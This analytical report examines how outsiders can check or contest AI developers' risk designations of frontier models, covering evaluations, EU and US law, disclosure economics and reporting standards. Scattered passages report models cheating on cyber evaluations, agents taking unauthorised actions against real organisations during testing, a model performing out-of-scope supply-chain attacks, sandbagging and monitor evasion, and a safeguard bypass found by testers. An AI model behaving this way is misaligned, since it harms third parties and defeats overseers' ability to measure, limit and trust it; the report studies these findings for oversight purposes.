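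Both results suggest that a warning persuades few people by itself. Neither shows that repetition is the reason, since people may have been unconvinced from the start. To find out, researchers would have to show comparable groups different histories of designations, some later confirmed and some lifted, and then measure how each group responded to a new designation.

### The cost of a miss

A developer could reduce false alarms by designating fewer models, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones. The weather studies only partly support the common assumption that a single miss would destroy more trust than a long series of false alarms. In the road-salting experiment, people who saw 11 missed freezes stopped following the advice, although they rated it as trustworthy as the other participants did.

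Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also tested a forecast that often failed to warn of extreme seasons. When the final forecast contained no warning, people who had experienced these misses offered an average of 202 points for protection, compared with 170 among people used to accurate forecasts, because they had become less willing to rely on the absence of a warning. They also offered slightly more when there was a warning, so the misses had not made them ignore warnings. If AI follows the same pattern, an attack using a model that its developer had cleared would mainly reduce confidence in other clearances. Governments might then insist on safeguards for models that did not need them.

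A rough calculation shows how much an attack without warning would have to damage trust to justify the false alarms. Suppose designated models have an average 5% chance of being dangerous, and one dangerous model in ten leads to a visible attack. Then 100 designations would include 95 false alarms and five dangerous models. If the developer had designated none of the 100, it could expect half an attack without warning. Avoiding that would justify 95 false alarms only if one such attack reduced trust as much as 190 false alarms. That ratio is high, but people would remember a deadly attack for decades, while hardly anyone ever learns that a particular designation was a false alarm.

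## How outsiders can check or contest a designation

It is much easier for an outsider to prove that a company failed to designate a dangerous model than to prove that it designated a harmless one.

It is easier for an outsider to show that a company missed a dangerous model than to show that a designated model is harmless. Showing that a model is dangerous takes one convincing demonstration, such as a working attack on a well-defended system. To show that it is harmless, the outsider has to establish that it would fail at whatever an attacker might try, which the company could not do even with better access. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how little a run of failures proves. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, but a model that could break 35% of such targets would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all seven. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row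 to be similarly confident that the success rate was below 1%.

Outsiders can also criticise the company's reasoning without proving anything about the model. AI Lab Watch did this when it argued that OpenAI's doubt about ChatGPT agent applied equally to o3. A biologist who thought a designation unnecessary could point to a model with the same scores that the company had not designated. Such comparisons can show that a company was inconsistent, but not which decision was wrong.

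How much a critic has to prove also depends on the company's rule. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a critic who wanted a model designated only had to show that the company had not ruled out the danger. Since the 2026 rewrite, a critic who disputes a model's clearance for automated research capability has to argue that the model has that capability.

Biologists, security staff and others whose work the safeguards block have the most reason to contest a needless designation. But each of them usually loses only some time, and many can switch to another model. Safety researchers, governments, possible victims and rivals that have paid for their own safeguards have a stronger motive to look for missed dangers. The companies have little reason to invite either kind of challenge. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as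 trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably risky.

Outsiders also need clear thresholds, because they can't otherwise show that a company misapplied one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The study also found that vague wording often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores assess the companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and several companies have since rewritten those policies.

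### What the public can test

Public access to a designated model is a poor way to expose a false alarm, because the safeguards block the requests that would show whether it has a dangerous capability. If the model gives a useless answer, the user often can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge, refused, or passed the question to a weaker model.

Outside testing is better for finding dangerous models that were not designated, because those models usually have fewer safeguards. Models with published weights are the easiest to examine, since testers can remove their refusals. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

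Such a comparison could support a complaint that an open model had escaped designation. If a developer has designated a closed model, an open model of equal ability should raise the same doubt, whatever its own developer has announced. A model that trails the leaders may still warrant designation. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models in cyber capability, but it could still have been above a threshold that those models had passed months earlier.

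Outside testers face the same problems as the companies. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and other models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the models kept getting further as it let them generate more text, up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). A finding that a model could not complete an attack therefore depends partly on the tester's budget. High scores can also mislead because models can cheat, as AISI found them doing in all its cyber capability evaluations.

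Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI could no longer have reliably estimated the length of task the models could complete. A government laboratory can therefore also lack tests hard enough to rule out a capability.

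### Versions with safeguards removed

A tester can learn more from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio early versions of Astra, including one trained without refusals for biology, and turned off the classifiers during SecureBio's capability tests. OpenAI reports that Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two sets of virology questions, 57.8% and 57.7%. Astra scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, against 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse than Sol on another test, at 61.6% against 67.6%.

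OpenAI was already treating Sol as High in biology, so these results are a reason to treat Astra the same way. They don't show whether either model needs the designation. SecureBio took these scores from an ordinary early version and left out the questions that version refused, so they don't measure what the model would do if it answered everything.

As with Claude Opus 4, the version of Astra without refusals did not always perform best. On one of OpenAI's own tests of biological design, Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35. On another, the version without refusals scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Outside testers should therefore have access to both versions.

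AISI has had similar access in cybersecurity. It tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber classifiers disabled, as well as a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither version was commercially available, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

That testing also caused an accident. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since changed its security.

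AISI itself disclosed the accident, which is a good reason to trust its other reports. But the accident gives companies a legitimate reason to be careful about who receives such versions. A university group that wanted to contest a designation would need permission and also secure facilities, which few groups have.

### What the raw results can add

Even without access to the model, an outsider could learn a lot from the company's individual test results. For example, Astra passed OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge when the company counted refusals as successes. The published scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refused questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the 80% threshold.

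The fairest score depends on whether Astra could have correctly answered the 16 questions it refused. Ten more correct answers would have brought it to the threshold. Someone who doubted the High designation could therefore ask OpenAI to put those 16 questions to a version that doesn't refuse. That would settle whether Astra had really passed this test, though not whether it was dangerous.

Records of how a model reached its answers can matter as much as the answers. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because its staff read these records and found that some versions of the model had learned how many options were correct in each question from the name of a setting in the testing software. An outsider who saw only the final score could not have found this. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly. METR similarly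 had to see the questions to discover that a survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had grouped a 40% chance with a negligible one.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some material. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarises a fuller internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. The company also keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private, though it has shown them to selected outside experts for feedback.

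### Who pays the evaluators and who publishes

AISI is part of the British government and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so both are funded by taxpayers rather than by fees from the companies they examine. They still need those companies' cooperation to get early or unrestricted access to models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In late 2024, the two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, though either company could have declined.

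Private evaluators have different incentives. Irregular is a commercial security company whose customers include AI developers, while SecureBio is a non-profit. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. A paid evaluator may want repeat business, and an unpaid one may fear losing access. Both incentives encourage evaluators to be tactful towards developers, though neither proves bias.

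Control over publication varies too. OpenAI decided what to print in Astra's system card, which includes results from AISI, SecureBio and Irregular. Some evaluators also publish separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is Irregular's own account of the tests it carried out with OpenAI, and AISI runs its own blog. Readers rarely see the agreements between developers and evaluators, so they usually can't tell whether a developer had the right to delay or veto a finding.

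### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on Astra is a useful example because the institute published some of its findings through OpenAI and others on its own. Before Astra's release in September 2026, the institute studied whether people could still oversee the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

One test used competition mathematics problems that Astra had to solve without writing out any reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra would solve half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's result might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

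In another test, AISI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way. Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. OpenAI's version of this test gave 60.9% and 16.1% for reasoning of moderate length. The figures aren't directly comparable, but both organisations found that Astra complied much more often than Sol, so neither result is likely to have come from a faulty test.

AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether the model evaded monitors, and it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. It did not have time to finish its tests of Astra as an agent. The summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI provides to users were missing in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyberattacks.

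None of this tests OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, which depends on whether the model can break into well-defended systems. Irregular's tests came closer to testing this, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target in them. Astra did better on Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, solving nine at least once and succeeding in 59% of attempts on average.

AISI's results matter more for OpenAI's decision not to designate Astra as Critical in biology. Astra scored on the safe side of the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI used for that decision. The score closest to its threshold was 0.528 against 0.600, almost the same as Sol's 0.529. OpenAI admitted that setting thresholds for the other three tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

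A critic who thought Astra should have received a designation could question those thresholds, or suspect that the model had deliberately done badly. OpenAI had found that Astra could do this undetected. AISI's finding that Astra can do much more without visible reasoning makes this worry more credible, but it is far from evidence that Astra underperformed on those four tests.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published a separate finding that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI saw such out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits.

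OpenAI had announced that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. Both findings could be correct because the tests differed, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have had too favourable an impression of Astra. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators publish independently. It also supports OpenAI's decision to guard against harmful actions by the model as well as misuse by people, though it doesn't show how capable the model is.

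### Confirmation in confidence

When evidence is too dangerous to publish, the public has to rely on someone who has seen it. This happened in 2026, after weaknesses were discovered in widely used cryptography. Companies and governments had to persuade people that the finding was real without revealing it, though the case did not involve a designation under a safety policy.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. The British agency had learned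 of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse directed questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

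The official statements are good evidence that the companies had found something real. A national cybersecurity agency would risk its reputation by confirming a made-up finding, and the NSA was asking operators of sensitive networks to do expensive work. But the two companies and two agencies were not four independent checks, because the US government had heard from the companies and Britain had heard from the US. Martin's report does not mention whether British cryptographers reproduced the result. The companies' statement also does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, so even their separate discoveries may not confirm each other.

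The public still could not tell how serious the problem was. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US government had explained whether the discoveries weakened the affected systems or broke them completely. People online speculated that much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. In *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, Tangermann (2026) quoted the NSA's milder wording under a headline that claimed much more.

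Anthropic had been able to publish similar research in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. The attacks affected no system in use, so other cryptographers could study them without putting anyone at risk.

A company can sometimes demonstrate an ability without revealing how it works. If it had a practical way to recover secret keys, outsiders could generate new keys and see whether it recovered them. But this would reveal which algorithm was vulnerable, and it wouldn't work for an attack that was still too slow to run. A company can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential document, so that anyone can check that the document hasn't changed when the company later releases it. Developers could do this with their private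 test results and thresholds, so that they couldn't quietly rewrite them after a dispute began.

Confirming a precautionary designation in confidence would be harder than confirming a mathematical attack. An attack either works or doesn't, so an official can usefully call it valid. For a precautionary designation, the official would be confirming that a risk could not be ruled out, and the public would need to know how strong the doubt was and what standard the official had used.

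### The procedure in European law

The European Union's AI Act provides a formal way to dispute a designation, but only for the law's own category of models with "systemic risk", not for the categories in company policies. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in that category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

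This presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, it can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category, and the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

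The law also lets the Commission designate models below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it.

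A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can request a reassessment after at least six months. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. The developer can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

Only the developer can request this reassessment. A biologist blocked by a classifier can't request one, and a researcher who thinks the Commission has missed a model can send evidence to the panel but can't make the panel raise an alert. A successful request also wouldn't remove a company's own designation. Systemic risk is a much broader category than CBRN-3 or High, so a model can pose systemic risk without reaching either threshold.

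The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

The code also improves outsiders' access to models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or the company can't find suitable evaluators. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can generally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by up to 30 business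 days, or longer if publishing would increase the risk.

Someone contesting a designation would need these conditions. Their main weakness is that the company chooses the evaluators and decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip the outside test.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state punish developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

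A precautionary designation is hard to contest because an outsider who wanted to show that "we cannot rule it out" was false would need evidence that the company had ruled the risk out, or had never seriously tried to find out. A confident finding that a model is not dangerous is easier to challenge, because internal results might contradict it. In either case, the evidence would probably have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and Anthropic (2026) has expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy, including a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

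Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, so outsiders can supply evidence but can't bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A company that writes a vague framework also makes fewer specific commitments that it could be penalized for breaking.

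New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and lawmakers then amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act gives the state more information and a way to punish developers, but no procedure for deciding whether a particular model belongs above a threshold.

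### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has an internal way to bring in outsiders, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. When Anthropic gave the trust this power in April 2026, it also let the trust approve the company's choice of reviewers and promised it regular briefings.

The trust's power to approve reviewers makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a sympathetic one. But Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and outsiders have no right to make the trust act. A review also covers a whole Risk Report, so the reviewer might spend little time on the disputed designation. Anthropic does not have to change a designation when a reviewer disagrees with it. METR could not force changes either, but its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 had some effect because it could publish its criticisms.

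### No standing appeal

None of these procedures lets a biologist who has been blocked or a worried safety researcher require anyone to reconsider a company's own designation. A critic can publish an objection, send evidence to a regulator or ask the company for better access, but the company doesn't have to reply.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith, and to involve independent reviewers in decisions about access. This would make it easier for critics to gather evidence, but it would not create a body to rule on it.

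An appeal would need a panel that could see confidential results, order further tests and publish its decision. The panel could reasonably require different evidence for a missed danger than for a false alarm. Someone alleging a missed danger might only have to show a specific and plausible route to severe harm, which the company would then have to answer. Someone alleging a false alarm would need evidence about that model, such as results from a version that doesn't refuse requests. The safeguards could stay in place during a false-alarm appeal, while the panel ordered quicker exemptions for legitimate users.

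The EU's requirement for new reasons would help keep rivals and campaigners from refiling the same complaint, but its six-month wait would be too long for many AI models. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra in 25 days, and developers often release a successor within a few months. Unless a panel could decide within weeks, or extend its decision to later models where the same question arose, many of its rulings would concern models that few people still used.

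## What a company would have to publish to be believed

Most people can't test a designated model or make its developer reconsider, so they have to judge the designation by what the developer publishes. If the developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger, that gives them very little evidence. A developer can say this without doing any work, and an outsider would need evidence from inside the company to show that it was false.

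Suppose readers think a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and they expect its developer to issue a "cannot rule out the risk" statement for 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. The statement should then raise their estimate only to 5.6%. If the developer issued it for just 20% of harmless models, their estimate should rise to 19%. Readers need a record of the developer's decisions to know which figure applies.

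### Why the bare statement is cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private knowledge and a receiver whose decision affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

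Suppose a developer knows the probability that its model is dangerous, while readers consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The developer wants readers to guess ten percentage points too high, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between readers' actual guess and the guess that side wants. The developer can then credibly send at most two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which lead readers to guess 15% and 65%. A developer whose true figure is 30% would like them to guess 40%, which is halfway between those guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Readers would not believe anything more precise, because the developer would exaggerate. If it wanted to raise their guess by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from it.

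If the developer instead wanted to look ten points safer than it was, the dividing line would move to 70%, and the higher message would become the more precise one. A warning is therefore more informative from a company trying to look safe than from one trying to look powerful. AI developers want both to impress investors and to reassure governments, so readers can't easily tell whether to adjust the stated risk up or down.

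### When readers should suspect silence

A company is more likely to be believed if it can show evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can hide information but can't lie about it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman in this position. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied similar reasoning to sellers who know more than buyers about their products.

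Suppose there are ten developers, each with evidence of a different quality, rated from 1 to 10. If readers assume that unpublished evidence is of average quality, 5.5, the developers with 6 or more will publish. The remaining evidence then averages 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst evidence has nothing to gain from publishing.

AI companies don't behave this way, partly because the conditions don't hold. Readers often can't tell whether a missing result means that a test went badly or that the company never ran it. The company may also have an innocent reason for silence, because some details would help attackers. A standard list of what to publish would help readers notice missing results. Someone trustworthy would need to look at the material that has to stay secret.

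### When costly safeguards are convincing

A company can also try to prove its sincerity by giving something up. The best-known theory of such costly signals is Michael Spence's, from 1973. In Milgrom's summary, Spence treated higher education as an attempt by talented workers to signal their talent to employers. A degree can do this even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as getting one is too hard to be worthwhile for less talented workers. A costly signal works only if it is less worthwhile for the people it is supposed to exclude.

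Safeguards don't automatically meet this condition, because a classifier costs the same to run whether the company is worried or not. The difference has to come from what the company expects to gain. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards to the company, *G* its gain from the announcement itself, and *B* the value it places on the harm it expects the safeguards to prevent. An unworried company has a *B* of about zero, so it designates the model only if *G* is greater than *C*. A worried company designates it if *G* + *B* is greater than *C*. The designation therefore shows genuine worry only when

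*G* < *C* < *G* + *B*

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, the publicity is worth $10 million, and a worried company values preventing the harm at $100 million. An unworried company would lose $40 million by designating the model, so readers can believe that a company that does so is worried. If the publicity were worth $60 million, both companies would designate the model, and readers couldn't tell which one was worried. The same would happen if the publicity were worth only $10 million but the announcement led a government to impose the same safeguards on everyone, and this brought the company another $45 million in business from smaller competitors. Even an unworried company would then gain $55 million, $5 million more than the safeguards cost.

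By this reasoning, designations become less convincing as safeguards improve. When the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell, it became easier to justify applying them to a model that might be harmless, but doing so also became weaker evidence that the company was worried. A designation is even weaker evidence if the company would have kept the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it had Claude Opus 4's final test results, so the expense is good evidence that it was worried about its coming models, but weaker evidence of how it interpreted this model's scores.

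Users bore part of the burden of GPT-5.3-Codex's designation. When OpenAI tested its cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 24.1% of the model responses the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use. Such mistakes make the designation more credible only to the extent that OpenAI loses business over them.

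Much of what OpenAI gave up with Astra was hidden from outsiders. They could not see which internal work it had paused or how much it lost by pausing, whereas an employer can check a job applicant's degree.

A better signal would be a promise that is expensive only for an insincere company, just as a warranty is expensive only for a manufacturer whose products often break. For example, a developer could promise to fund a large independent trial if it had not confirmed or lifted the designation within a year. It would expect to pay little if it intended to settle the question, but the full cost of the trial if it wanted to leave the question open for publicity.

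Even if a company could prove that its staff are sincerely worried, they could be wrong, so readers also need the evidence.

### A reporting standard and how companies score on it

The most detailed standard for publishing such evidence is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere drew up in August 2025 with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover how a company's report should explain the threat, how each test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results and their uncertainty, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The researchers consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28.

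The standard measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are, so a company could get a full score for honestly describing a bad test. It also covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, not trials with people, although the planning trial was central to the decision on Claude Opus 4. An appendix offers preliminary advice on such trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. Many of those interviewed strongly doubted that a task done entirely on paper or on a computer, such as planning an attack, is a good substitute for the real thing.

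Version 1 appears to be the only version so far. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, includes questions about selective reporting, such as whether a developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and who received the results and when.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It graded each benchmark separately. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met on its best-reported benchmark.

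| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These three companies were among the most open at the time, and all had published their reports before the standard existed. The graders had helped write the standard and acknowledged that others might grade differently, but they gave the companies a chance to object. The best examples of each practice, drawn from all the reports, at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed its conclusion.

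Small omissions can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report gave intervals for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison, while the other two reports gave human scores but no intervals.

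Companies' promises to publish are too vague to prevent such gaps. In its safety policy, for example, Nvidia promises to include all relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model reports. Stelling and colleagues gave the policy half marks for sharing results because it does not specifically commit Nvidia to publishing them or mention telling governments about severe risks.

### Eight things to publish

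For a precautionary designation, readers need to know how the company tested the model, how strong the doubt is, and what would resolve it. Eight kinds of information would cover most of this.

A company should publish its rule-out and rule-in thresholds and show that it fixed them before testing. Otherwise it can decide what a score means after seeing it. It should also explain how it combines the results to reach a decision. An invented report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists five conditions, including an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and raises the model's risk level if at least three are met. With a rule like this, readers can tell which results the decision depended on.

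A company also needs to settle the wording of its policy in advance. In the same document where it designated GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant internal use to require safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, the second of which it could not yet measure robustly. That may well have been the intention, but readers had only OpenAI's word for it. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Claude Opus 4 without publicly defining them. The system card did describe the capabilities that would call for those protections, so readers could judge that part of the claim.

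If a company publishes sample sizes and intervals, readers can tell whether the doubt comes from a worrying result or a small study. Anthropic did not explain what the "±" meant in the results of the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, although a reader's estimate of the uncertainty depends heavily on it and a few words would have been enough.

Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, whether the score is high or low. A high score may exaggerate the danger from novices if experts spent weeks refining the prompts. The company should therefore report the tools used, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and how often the model refused.

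The company should also publish the results that pointed against its decision. Companies that hide safety evidence usually hide signs of danger, as Merck did when it obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A company that profits from sounding alarmed would instead be tempted to leave out reassuring results.

A probability, or a range, would be much more informative than "cannot rule out". Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, so it presumably had some numbers it could have published with suitable warnings.

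Readers also have little reason to trust a developer's stated probability unless someone will score it. One common rule sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model proves dangerous and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that believes and reports a probability of 5% expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. Reporting 30% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.11. Honesty always gives the lowest expected penalty, but the rule only works if someone eventually determines whether the model was dangerous and keeps a public record.

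The company should name the evidence that would lift or confirm the designation, and a date by which it will decide. Reed and colleagues thought it especially important to state what would have led to a higher risk rating. For a precautionary designation, it is just as important to state what would have cleared the model, because otherwise readers can't tell whether any result would have been enough.

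Readers can see how close a decision was if the company reports internal disagreement. In another invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, three of a safety team's eight members disagree with the rating, and the report summarises their reasons and how the company responded. A company can do this without naming anyone.

Finally, the company should say what outside reviewers saw and what it withheld from them. Readers have reason to distrust a result if they know that no reviewer has seen it.

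### Three designations compared

The next table shows how three documents score against this list: the system cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's notice of 7 August 2026 about Astra. The scores cover only what each document contains about the designation. "Partly" means something important is missing.

| Item | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Astra notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed before testing | Partly: many thresholds, but not when Anthropic set them | Partly: what passing means, but no values in the text | No |
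| Sample sizes and intervals | Partly: group sizes, but an undefined "±" | Partly: numbers of attempts, but no intervals in the text | No |
| Elicitation effort | Partly: tools and model versions, but not the full method | Partly: tools and attempts, but not the full method | No |
| Results pointing each way | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability or range | No | No | No |
| What would lift or confirm it, and by when | No | No | No |
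| Internal dissent | No: an internal critique, but not what it said | No | No |
| What reviewers saw and what was withheld | Yes | Partly: outside testers, but not whether they saw the withheld safeguards report | No: only plans for outside testing |

Some of these grades are debatable. Anthropic gets a "yes" on the last item because it named the kinds of material it withheld and wrote that its testing partners received the complete assessment. A stricter grader might object that it did not say which thresholds were secret. The separate announcement for Claude Opus 4 would not improve Anthropic's score, since it includes no test or date for removing the protections.

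OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that a company interested only in looking powerful and responsible would have left out. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes Irregular's less alarming results, which weakened OpenAI's case for designating the model as dangerous. The card also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards in about ten hours.

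The Astra notice gets no credit, although it concerned the most serious of the three designations. OpenAI defined the Critical threshold and listed its new precautions, but described its evidence only as preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. The comparison is a little unfair, because the detailed evidence followed in September. A quick notice is useful even without evidence, but this one could have included a rough probability and a date for the full account.

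Every document leaves out the probability, the conditions for ending the designation and the internal dissent. A company can publish all three without helping an attacker, so the danger of revealing details does not explain why they are missing.

### What has to stay secret

Sample sizes, confidence intervals, deadlines and the number of dissenters are safe to publish. Overall scores and thresholds usually are too, but a separate score for each step of making a weapon could show an attacker where the model helps most. Test questions, the model's answers, detailed threat scenarios and ways around the safeguards should go only to cleared reviewers. Companies also have other reasons to keep some material private. Future models could learn the answers to published test questions in training, and some elicitation methods are commercially valuable.

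A company can often publish part of an item. For example, it could black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question and still show how difficult the question is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* does not penalise a company for withholding hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and the report includes a relevant statement from that body.

A statement from outside reviewers should specify what they saw, how long they had, and whether the secret results supported the company's conclusion. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic promised the US and UK government institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. Readers therefore knew who would be able to check the evidence, but the system card did not include a verdict from either institute.

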